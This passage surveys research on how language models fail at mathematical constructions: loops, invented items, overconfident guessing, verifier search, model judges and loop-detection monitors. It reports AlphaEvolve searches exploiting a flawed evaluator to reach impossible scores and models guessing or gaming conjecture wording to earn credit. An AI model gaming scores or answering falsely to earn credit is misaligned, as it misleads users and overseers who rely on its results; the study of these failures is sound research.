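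Within a single list, the models usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats. Larger models gave more correct items, more inventions and fewer repeats. This pattern held when the prompt left out the number 25. In that case, repeats fell from an average of 16.4 in the smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in the larger ones, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. For subjects that don't exist, such as the works of a made-up comic artist, the share of invented items rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

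The definition of a repeat explains part of the order within a list. An item counts as a repeat only if it has already appeared, so the first item can't be a repeat, and later items have more earlier ones to match. Ivgi and colleagues compared the order with random shuffles, which don't account for this. But the definition can't explain why correct items come before invented ones, or why larger models invent more.

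A bigger limitation for constructions is that the test measures recall of facts, and the researchers deliberately avoided complex reasoning. A model looking for a matrix of rank 3 may know all the facts it needs and still not see how to construct one.

There seems to be no direct replication with reasoning models, and later results only partly fit the original finding. The Gemma 4 model whose list of constellations ended in repeated lines of "Volans" followed a similar order. But reasoning training made Phi-4 loop more, and with reasoning on, the largest Gemma 4 model looped more than the smaller ones. So stronger models don't always move from repetition towards invention.

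If a model can fail without looping, a lack of loops is poor evidence of competence. A strong model that has no proof might cite an invented lemma instead of repeating itself as a weaker model would. Several models cited invented lemmas in First Proof.

### Wordy answers to short questions

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, also looked for signs of uncertainty, but in much shorter answers. They asked 14 models questions whose correct answers are at most three words long, told the models to be as concise as possible, and counted any answer of more than three tokens as wordy. For example, one model was asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries and replied "It is very large". Another was asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear and listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, when the answer was bunny costumes.

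The researchers scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. Concise answers scored an average of 12.07 points higher than wordy ones across five sets of questions. The largest gap was 27.61 points, for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers. The true difference may be larger, because longer answers have more chances to include the right word. However, wordy answers scored higher in 7 of the 70 combinations of model and question set, by up to 9.43 points.

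The paper also suggests how uncertainty might cause wordiness. When a model is unsure, its probabilities for the first token are spread over many options, so no informative one stands out. It then tends to pick a safe opening, such as words from the question, and has to keep writing to finish the sentence. Measures of uncertainty rose with answer length in the four models tested. But the study didn't compare answers to the same question, so hard questions could have caused both the wordiness and the errors. The results also may not apply to a model that spends 100,000 tokens searching for a graph, which is very different from giving a four-token answer.

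### Reasoning length as a sign of error

Studies of reasoning length are closer to the case of constructions. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested six reasoning models with 7 or 32 billion parameters on ten sets of questions. Length separated right from wrong answers about as well as the models' own statements of confidence, and adding the two usually worked better than either alone. The effect persisted after they adjusted for problem difficulty. They found no such signal in the same models before reasoning training, and concluded that this training creates it.

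In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) disputes that conclusion. Eight open-weight models answered 1,171 problems eight times each at temperature 0.6. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, length worked about equally well with and without reasoning, with average AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.878, and a model without reasoning training had the highest value. Althoubi attributes the conflicting findings to answer format. The AUROC for length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice, where lengths vary less. Devic and colleagues had used mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions.

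Constructions are open-ended, so length might be a useful signal for them too. But a correct 100 by 100 matrix is long even when the model is certain of it, so it would make sense to measure only the reasoning. The nearest figures come from HorizonMath, where GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about twice as much when it was wrong.

Some of the link between long output and wrong answers could be an artefact, because an answer cut off at the length limit is usually both long and wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) rules this out as the only cause, since longer answers were more often wrong even well below the limit. *LongReasonArena* (2025) used GPT-5 to analyse reasoning by the model QwQ. According to that analysis, a considerable part of the extra length in failed attempts came from returning to unstable or wrong hypotheses. This connects semantic loops to failure more directly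 than a token count can.

Length is still a poor predictor of whether a single answer is right. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but the lengths overlapped substantially. In Althoubi's study, the AUROC for length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower outside MATH-500 for all eight models. A length cut-off chosen on one kind of problem may therefore not work on another.

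In some tests, longer reasoning is not linked to lower accuracy, or is linked to higher accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that most models scored slightly better on answers with longer reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.50 on the quarter of its answers with the shortest reasoning and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. Guo and colleagues compared four models across areas of mathematics and found no clear correlation between length and accuracy. Long reasoning is also not a reliable sign that a problem is hard. *Performative Thinking?* describes models that were trained on records of a maze-search algorithm and often wrote far too much even for trivial mazes.

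The wording of an output adds less information than one might expect. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers on MATH-500. The count gave an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance, once the effect of length was removed, because long answers contain more of these words. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) also controls for length, on two sets of tasks. Repeated phrases were more common in wrong answers on only one set, and hedging words were clearly more common in wrong answers only on the other.

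### Several attempts at the same problem

Problem difficulty could explain much of this pattern, since models may both write more and fail more on hard problems. Comparing several attempts at the same problem removes that explanation. *ShorterBetter* (2025) tested two small DeepSeek models on 150 contest problems, with ten attempts at each. It excluded problems that a model always or never solved. On the rest, wrong answers were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other.

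Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, collected 128 answers per problem from two other small models and found the same pattern. When they read the answers, they traced the extra length to early mistakes, such as choosing the wrong approach. They then cut wrong answers short at various points and had the model continue from there. For most of these answers, the model was much less likely to succeed when it continued from just the first 20% than when it started over.

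These results are further evidence that length and failure are linked, but they also give less reason to conclude from a failure that the model can't do the task. In the *ShorterBetter* comparison, every long wrong answer was to a problem that the same model had solved in at least one other attempt. The tasks were therefore within the model's ability, and the long attempts failed because of an early mistake.

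The result doesn't cover problems that a model never solves, because the researchers left those out. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that the shortest of several answers was correct on over 80% of questions in two mathematics benchmarks, but those benchmarks are easy for current models.

### The same task at another setting

Changing a model's settings can matter as much as running it again. In the Endless Exam, at least 23 of Claude Fable 5.1's 33 failures at high effort were on problems it had solved at medium effort. GPT-5.6 Luna produced many more valid objects when it had access to code and the web. Anyone who saw only the worse run of either model would have underestimated it.

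Whether a loop occurs can also depend on the model. One AIME problem is to pair the letters A to L into six two-letter words, sort them alphabetically and find the probability that the last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating how the words are formed until it was repeating the same text verbatim. Pipis and colleagues gave the text just before that final loop to the model's teacher, QwQ-32B, which made substantial progress without looping, even under greedy decoding.

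This case supports a modest version of the inference, because the loop reflected a limit of the smaller model at that setting. Pipis and colleagues suspect that for every model, however large, some problems are hard enough to make it loop.

Changing a setting can also remove the warning sign of repetition without making the model more competent. Raising the temperature stopped most of the OpenThinker models' loops but left their answers long. In tests by Ivgi and colleagues, a higher temperature made Pythia-12B repeat itself less, but the model also invented more items and gave fewer correct ones.

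### Short, confident and wrong

A failure may show none of these signs. When GPT-OSS-120B called solvable MathConstraint problems impossible, its answers were mostly short, and they were complete.

Asking the model again may not expose such an error, because it may repeat it. To measure this, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem agree. If a model gives n wrong answers, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, this probability is

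```
C = sum over all a of  nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))
```

For example, suppose a model gives six wrong answers, four of them 12 and two of them 15. Then C = (4 · 3 + 2 · 1)/(6 · 5) = 14/30, or about 0.47. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. Wrong answers agreed more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, C rose from 0.141 to 0.263.

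Agreement among attempts is still a good sign, on average, that an answer is correct, with AUROCs above 0.9 on MATH-500 for both models. It hardly matters for an object that a program can test, since two different matrices can both be valid and the verifier will reject a wrong one however often the model submits it. Relying on agreement is riskier when the model claims that no object exists, because five attempts that all answer "impossible" may contain the same mistake.

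### What "beyond the model" can mean

Because competence depends on settings, tools and budget, a task can be beyond a model under some conditions and not others. Repeated failures set an upper limit on competence under the conditions tested. If competence is c and the attempts are independent, the probability of failing n times in a row is (1 − c)ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% when c is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so values of c up to that limit remain plausible:

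| Failures in a row | Highest plausible competence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |

A single failure is therefore very weak evidence that a task is beyond the model. GPT-5.5 failed all four of its attempts at the Nordic square problem in ComBench, but this is compatible with a success rate of about one half per attempt. Repeated attempts with greedy decoding are uninformative because they normally produce the same text.

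The text of failed answers can add evidence about whether a task is beyond the model. More attempts may help if the model goes wrong in a different place each time, but they probably won't if it makes the same false assumption in every attempt. Even then, the model may be able to solve the problem with a different prompt or with code.

Sometimes we know, without reading the output, that a model can't give the requested answer. The move list for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle can exceed the model's output limit, or the requested object may not exist.

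A defensible report of failure would state that a model failed in all 25 attempts at a given temperature, effort and budget, without tools. Saying that the model can't do the task also covers all the conditions nobody has tried. The claim applies to only one model, and the next one may succeed. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left 118 conjectures unresolved, and two later passes with other models produced proposed solutions to 43 of them.

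### Why models answer instead of abstaining

When a model has no solution, its most useful response is to say so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because the usual scoring rewards it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess that is correct with probability p scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

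They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. For a chosen threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. Answering then earns on average

```
p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)
```

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model should therefore answer only if its probability of being right exceeds the threshold. The table shows the effect on an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

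| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including the olympiad benchmark Omni-MATH, gave no credit for "I don't know". Construction benchmarks such as MathConstruct also encourage guessing, since an invalid object scores no lower than a missing one. First Proof's third batch instead scored solutions from −1 to 1 and gave 0 for a blank. If every solution were fully right or fully wrong, submitting one would raise the expected score only when its chance of being right was above one half.

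*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) makes a similar point about training. According to its abstract, almost all successful uses of reinforcement learning to train models to reason reward them only for correct answers. This often makes models worse at judging how confident to be and more likely to give wrong answers in other areas.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns the threshold argument into a training reward. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. The model states a confidence p, and the system treats the answer as an abstention whenever p is below the threshold t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p = q, so the model does best by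 stating its confidence accurately.

### Where the scoring argument falls short

Scoring can't be the only cause, because models produce falsehoods even before anyone grades their answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also analyse the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the model should invent facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. They admit that this doesn't explain invented references well, since most papers are mentioned many times. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

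The two papers also list limits of the proposal. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" treats small and serious errors alike and doesn't allow for hedged guesses. Users also rarely state a confidence threshold.

A further objection to heavily penalizing wrong answers is that, for constructions, it would discourage the kind of search that has found counterexamples. When a program can reject a wrong object in a second, a guess that works 1% of the time may be well worth making. The penalty makes more sense where checking takes a lot of work, as with proofs, citations and claims that no object exists. An answer could combine a freely guessed object with a carefully hedged explanation of it.

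### Whether models recognise their limits

Stating a penalty also lets researchers test how well models judge their own answers. For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them what an abstention would earn, which is equivalent to setting a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for an error. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 1, announcing the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than a model would have scored by always abstaining.

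This result only partly supports the scoring argument. The models responded to the incentive, which suggests that scoring affects how often they guess. But a model with accurate estimates of its chances would never average below zero, because it would abstain whenever an answer was likely to lose points. The models were therefore overconfident as well as prone to guessing. The questions were about facts, and newer models may do better.

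Telling a model to be careful doesn't guarantee careful answers, and it can make them worse. Ivgi and colleagues told instruction-trained models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they ran out. Nearly all of the models invented more items than they had without this instruction. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier.

Longer reasoning can also make a model less likely to recognise that a question has no answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models recognised that a question couldn't be settled in 77.1% of trials when they answered directly. The rate fell steadily to 62.1% as the instructions called for more reasoning, while accuracy on comparable questions that did have an answer stayed close to its initial 83.7%. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar pattern in Soohak, where more effort improved its score on sound questions but not on flawed ones. A model that reasons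 for longer may be more likely to produce a justification for an answer that isn't warranted, though neither result shows why.

A model's output also depends on which answers the prompt allows. MathConstraint gave models no way to report an unsuccessful search, whereas Jenne and colleagues accepted "unresolved" as an answer, which GPT-5.6 Sol gave for more than half of the conjectures. At least some current models therefore abstain on hard mathematics when the prompt gives them a clear way to do so. But without expert checks of GPT-5.6 Sol's other answers, we can't tell how often it should have abstained and didn't.

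## What reduces these failures, and what each remedy leaves

Models construct better objects when they can test them, as the runs with code on MathConstruct and the Endless Exam showed. Other remedies target false claims or loops. All these remedies rely on some kind of check, so the remaining failures are mostly ones the check doesn't cover.

### Search with a verifier

The simplest way to search for an object is to start with a random one, change it slightly and keep the change if the result scores better. To find a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no cycles of length three or four, a program could add and remove edges one at a time. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies this idea to programs instead of graphs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe a loop with three steps:

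- A language model receives some of the best programs so far, with advice from the user, and writes variations on them.
- An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs each new program and scores the object it produces.
- The higher-scoring programs go into the next round.

Searching among programs favours objects with a short description. The best graph in the example, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description, but many of the mediocre graphs where an ordinary search gets stuck may not.

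In the mode the team used most, each program is itself a search method. It receives the best object found so far and a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. A single call to the language model is slow and takes a lot of compute, but the resulting program can test millions of objects with little compute for each.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems the team tried, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8. In one improvement, it raised the record number of non-overlapping unit spheres that touch a central unit sphere in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The evaluator for this problem added up the overlaps between spheres, so an arrangement that nearly worked scored better than one that was far off. AlphaEvolve sometimes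 struggles on problems where no such score can guide the search.

The search discards invalid objects because they score badly, and false claims in the language model's text don't affect the score. But the user still contributes a good deal. In one problem, the aim is to find a set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} does this for n = 6. A set's score is the square of its size divided by n, so this one scores 16/6, or about 2.667. Lower scores are better, and the record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 integers whose differences cover every number up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record unaided, but it reached 2.6390 after the team gave it code for the Singer difference sets, a known family.

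### Flaws in the score

A search that tries many objects is also likely to find any that the evaluator scores wrongly. This happened on the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried. The overlap of a function f with a copy of itself shifted by t is ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx. The task was to find a nonnegative f with total area 1 that makes the smallest overlap, over all shifts t from 0 to 1, as large as possible. Mathematicians had proved that this smallest overlap can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The system always eventually found a highly irregular function on which the estimates failed, giving it an impossibly high score.

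For a simpler example, suppose an evaluator checks that a function is never negative by testing its values at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of these points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. The team encountered loopholes of this kind, where a condition had to hold at all points but the evaluator tested only some of them.

For the overlap problem, they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, whose integrals a program can compute exactly. This restriction worked on several related problems. The proven limit of 0.411 made the false scores easy to recognise. On a problem without such a limit, an inflated score could look like a new record until someone checked the object in another way.

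### When the model writes its own verifier

Many tasks come without an evaluator, so a model would have to write its own. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 faulty programs from programming contests. For each program, the model must construct an input that produces a wrong answer. The best model, o3-mini, succeeded on about 9% of the programs, although its contest rating suggests that it could solve nearly half of the underlying problems from scratch.

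The models rarely used random search, so the researchers explicitly asked for it. Each model wrote a generator of random inputs and a slow but simple program intended to be correct. The search ran for up to two minutes and stopped at the first input where the simple program and the faulty one disagreed. In another version, the search used a program known to be correct instead of the model's simple one. The table gives the percentage of faulty programs for which each model found a valid counterexample.

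| Model | Plain request | Random search, model's own checker | Random search, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.9 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| o3-mini | 8.6 | 8.3 | not reported |

With its own checker, random search helped two models and hurt the other two, though for o3-mini the difference was one program. The benchmark also disadvantages random search, because the researchers had removed programs that random inputs could break without any study of the code. Even so, o3-mini's searches broke a further 6% of the programs, which it had not broken with ordinary prompts or by running code.

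About 35% of the searches ended with a wrong counterexample, and in 86% of those cases an error in the model's supposedly simple program was the cause. Running the correct program helped much more than reading it. DeepSeek-V3 found counterexamples for 3.7% of the faulty programs when the prompt included the correct one, and for 15.1% when the search could test inputs against it. Models newer than these early 2025 ones probably write better checkers, but a wrong checker will still produce a wrong object.

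### Training models to disprove

Another approach is to train models on counterexamples so that they make better guesses. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CounterMath, an early benchmark for this skill. It has 1,216 statements from university textbooks, and a model must judge each one true or false, ideally by giving an example. GPT-4o then compares the model's examples with the textbook's. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, gave examples in 65.9% of its answers, but only 18.9% fully agreed with the textbook's approach. The second figure probably understates its ability, since a different example can be just as valid.

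*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check the examples instead. The method makes new problems by removing a hypothesis from a theorem. For example, removing "greater than 2" from the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd leaves the false claim that every prime number is odd, and the task is to find the counterexample, 2. Any counterexample must violate the removed hypothesis, because otherwise it would refute the original theorem too.

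This gives two things to reward. One model proposes a counterexample and another writes Lean proofs about it. A proof that the proposed number is an even prime counts for 0.8, and a proof that it is not greater than 2 counts for 0.2. The second proof is often easier, so the models have something to learn from even when the first proof fails. On problems held back for testing, the models solved about 49% at the first attempt after training with both rewards and 43% after training with only the main reward.

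The team made 575,039 candidate problems from 321,929 theorems. Some have no solution because the theorem is still true without the hypothesis that the program removes. For example, every positive multiple of 4 is even, and this remains true without the word "positive". The program first discards hypotheses that the original proof doesn't use, but a proof can use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need.

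On 1,058 problems translated from CounterMath into Lean, the trained pair solved 222 at the first attempt, while the best of nine other models solved 127. With nine attempts, the figures were 302 and 224. Most of the gain came from better proof writing, and less came from finding counterexamples, the step the training is named for. Before training, the pair solved 14.1% at the first attempt. Training only the model that proposes counterexamples raised this to 15.2%, training only the model that writes proofs raised it to 19.1%, and training both raised it to 20.9%.

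Lean also can't correct a badly stated problem. An earlier draft of the paper included an example that failed to negate the conclusion. This is like trying to refute the claim that every prime is odd by asking for an odd prime. Lean would accept 3, which doesn't refute the claim. Zenan Li and colleagues corrected the example after a reader pointed out the error.

Training of this kind could even encourage models to exploit the omission of hypotheses that authors take for granted, as some did in the study of 200 conjectures. Models that learn from theorems with a missing hypothesis practise finding counterexamples that the hypothesis would have ruled out. No one has tested whether this makes them more likely to refute a conjecture as worded and miss the intended one.

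### Checking by another model

A second model can read the prose that a verifier does not check, but it also passes many bad proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 human experts graded more than 1,300 model-written proofs for 272 university-level problems, and seven language models then graded the same proofs. A score of 0.9 or more out of 1 was a pass.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
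|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

In the last column, a flawed proof is one that the human experts rejected. By these figures, about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed was flawed. That may be tolerable when two thirds of the proofs are right. But if only a tenth were right, as on a hard set of problems, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, then out of 1,000 proofs it would pass about 91 of the 100 good ones and 342 of the 900 flawed ones. Nearly four in five of the proofs it passed would be wrong.

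The judges were especially generous in combinatorics, where proofs often need a construction. Llama 4 Maverick's scores there were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. A stricter marking scheme hardly changed GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts, which went from 0.69 to 0.67. But the scheme was stricter mainly about the use of advanced theorems, and the experts hadn't used it, so the result is weak evidence about whether better instructions for finding errors would help.

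In one case reported by Gonzalez and colleagues, judges gave 0.5 and even 0.9 to a supposed construction of Venn diagrams that, according to the paper, cannot exist for six or more sets. A judge quoted in the paper puts the limit at three. Venn diagrams exist for any number of sets, so either limit could hold only if the problem restricts the shapes allowed. Even identical convex polygons turned about a common centre can form a Venn diagram for any number of sets if their edges may overlap. For three sets, the shape can be a regular octagon with sides labelled 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 in order and a thin triangle attached to every side labelled 1. This shape and two copies, turned by one and two sides, form a Venn diagram because no two runs of three consecutive labels around the octagon are the same. Longer label cycles with the corresponding property exist for any larger number of sets. The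 case is therefore doubtful evidence that the judges passed an impossible object, but it shows how hard it is to grade a construction from its description alone.

Some systems use a second model's criticism to revise an answer before submitting it. If two critics each had GPT-5.2 Pro's error rate and their errors were independent, both would pass only about 14% of flawed proofs, but two copies of the same model probably share many errors. Narrowing the critic's task can help, as in the audit of unsupported premises, but a narrow critic misses other errors. Whole systems' scores varied widely in First Proof's third batch, but the systems also differed in their underlying models and budgets, so the scores don't isolate the effect of criticism.

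### Checking by a proof assistant

Lean checks every step of a proof, so it can confirm claims that no numerical test could settle because they cover infinitely many objects. AlphaEvolve's work on Kakeya sets shows how proof checking can be combined with a search. The points in this problem have whole-number coordinates modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to find one that is as small as possible.

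In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Another Google model, Deep Think, proved that the set has

```
p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8
```

points. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The team compared such formulas with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned a proof into Lean code.

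The same chain failed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, which made it too difficult for AlphaProof. The proof also gave only an approximate size, which the team could not compare with exact counts, so they had to check the proof by hand.

Many machine-written proofs still come without a formal check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on unsolved problems, and Retraction Watch (2026) reports that it withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, which leaves roughly 400 without it. Lean, a program that checks proofs, would normally reject a step with a wrong sign, so the three withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no complete formal proof. The three withdrawals can't be used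 to estimate the error rate, because a day is far too short to read the other manuscripts, and Retraction Watch quotes a prediction that more errors will turn up.

For manuscripts that do have code, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the problem, as with OpenAI's ten results from August. This takes much less work than checking the proof, but the misstated problem in *Learning to Disprove* shows that it can't be skipped.

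### An alarm for loops

None of these checks helps if the model gets stuck and never submits anything. Raising the temperature is only a partial cure. Duan and colleagues instead try to predict a loop before it starts. Their alarm monitors the model's internal state, the list of numbers that the model computes as it writes. It covers only statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat, and it works in four steps:

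1. Before use, train a simple classifier on internal states from looping and normal text. Its score is positive when a state resembles a loop.
2. After each new sentence, average the internal states over that sentence and compute the score x.
3. Subtract r, the average score in normal text, and add the result to a running total S. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if S stays above a threshold h for a set number of sentences.

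As a formula, the total after sentence i is

```
S(i) = max(0, S(i − 1) + x(i) − r)
```

The team sets the threshold in proportion to the highest total in a sample of normal runs. In this invented example, r is −0.5, the threshold is 3 and the total must exceed it for two sentences in a row:

| Sentence | Score x | x − r | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
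| 3 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.8 |

Sentence 3 cancels almost all the effect of the high score at sentence 2. The scores stay high from sentence 4 on, and the alarm goes off at sentence 7.

In tests on eight open-weight models under greedy decoding, the alarm caught 64% to 76% of loops, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition began. It also went off in 24% to 34% of normal runs. When the total didn't have to stay high for several sentences, the alarm caught a few more loops but went off in 40% to 62% of normal runs.

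About half of the test runs contained loops, a far higher share than most current models would produce. Suppose instead that one run in twenty loops, and that the alarm catches 76% of loops and goes off in 28% of normal runs, as it did for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In 1,000 runs, it would correctly flag 38 of the 50 loops and wrongly flag 266 of the 950 normal runs, so seven in eight alarms would be false. Stopping the model at each alarm would discard much useful work, so a milder response, such as saving the text and starting a second attempt alongside the first, seems more sensible.

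The early warning could still be useful, because a second model can rescue the reasoning more easily before the final loop than after it, as in the AIME example with QwQ-32B. The published tests measure how well the warning predicts loops, but not whether acting on it leads to more correct answers. The warning also requires access to the model's internal states, which users of closed models don't have. It doesn't cover number loops, which Duan and colleagues left out because repeated digits are often part of a correct calculation.

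### Permission to answer "unresolved"

The simplest remedy is a prompt that lets the model answer "unresolved". GPT-5.6 Sol often used this option in the study of 200 conjectures. No study seems to have given a model the same construction problems with and without the option, so its effect on false claims and invalid objects is unknown.

Such a study would also need to count the valid objects that a model no longer finds because it gives up too soon. One AlphaEvolve experiment suggests that such losses could occur. The task was to find small Nikodym sets in a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime. A Nikodym set contains, for every point of the plane, all the other points of some line through that point. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points that grew only like q log q. When the team repeated the experiment and mentioned that a set could leave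 out about q^(3/2) points, AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched that figure, although the hint contained no method.

This is a single experiment with a search system, and allowing a model to answer "unresolved" is different from telling it that no object exists. Still, if telling a model that an object exists improves the search, suggesting that it may not exist could make the search worse. On an open problem, nobody can honestly promise that the object exists. The prompt writer can at least ask the model to give its best partial result and to distinguish "I found no object" from "no such object exists".
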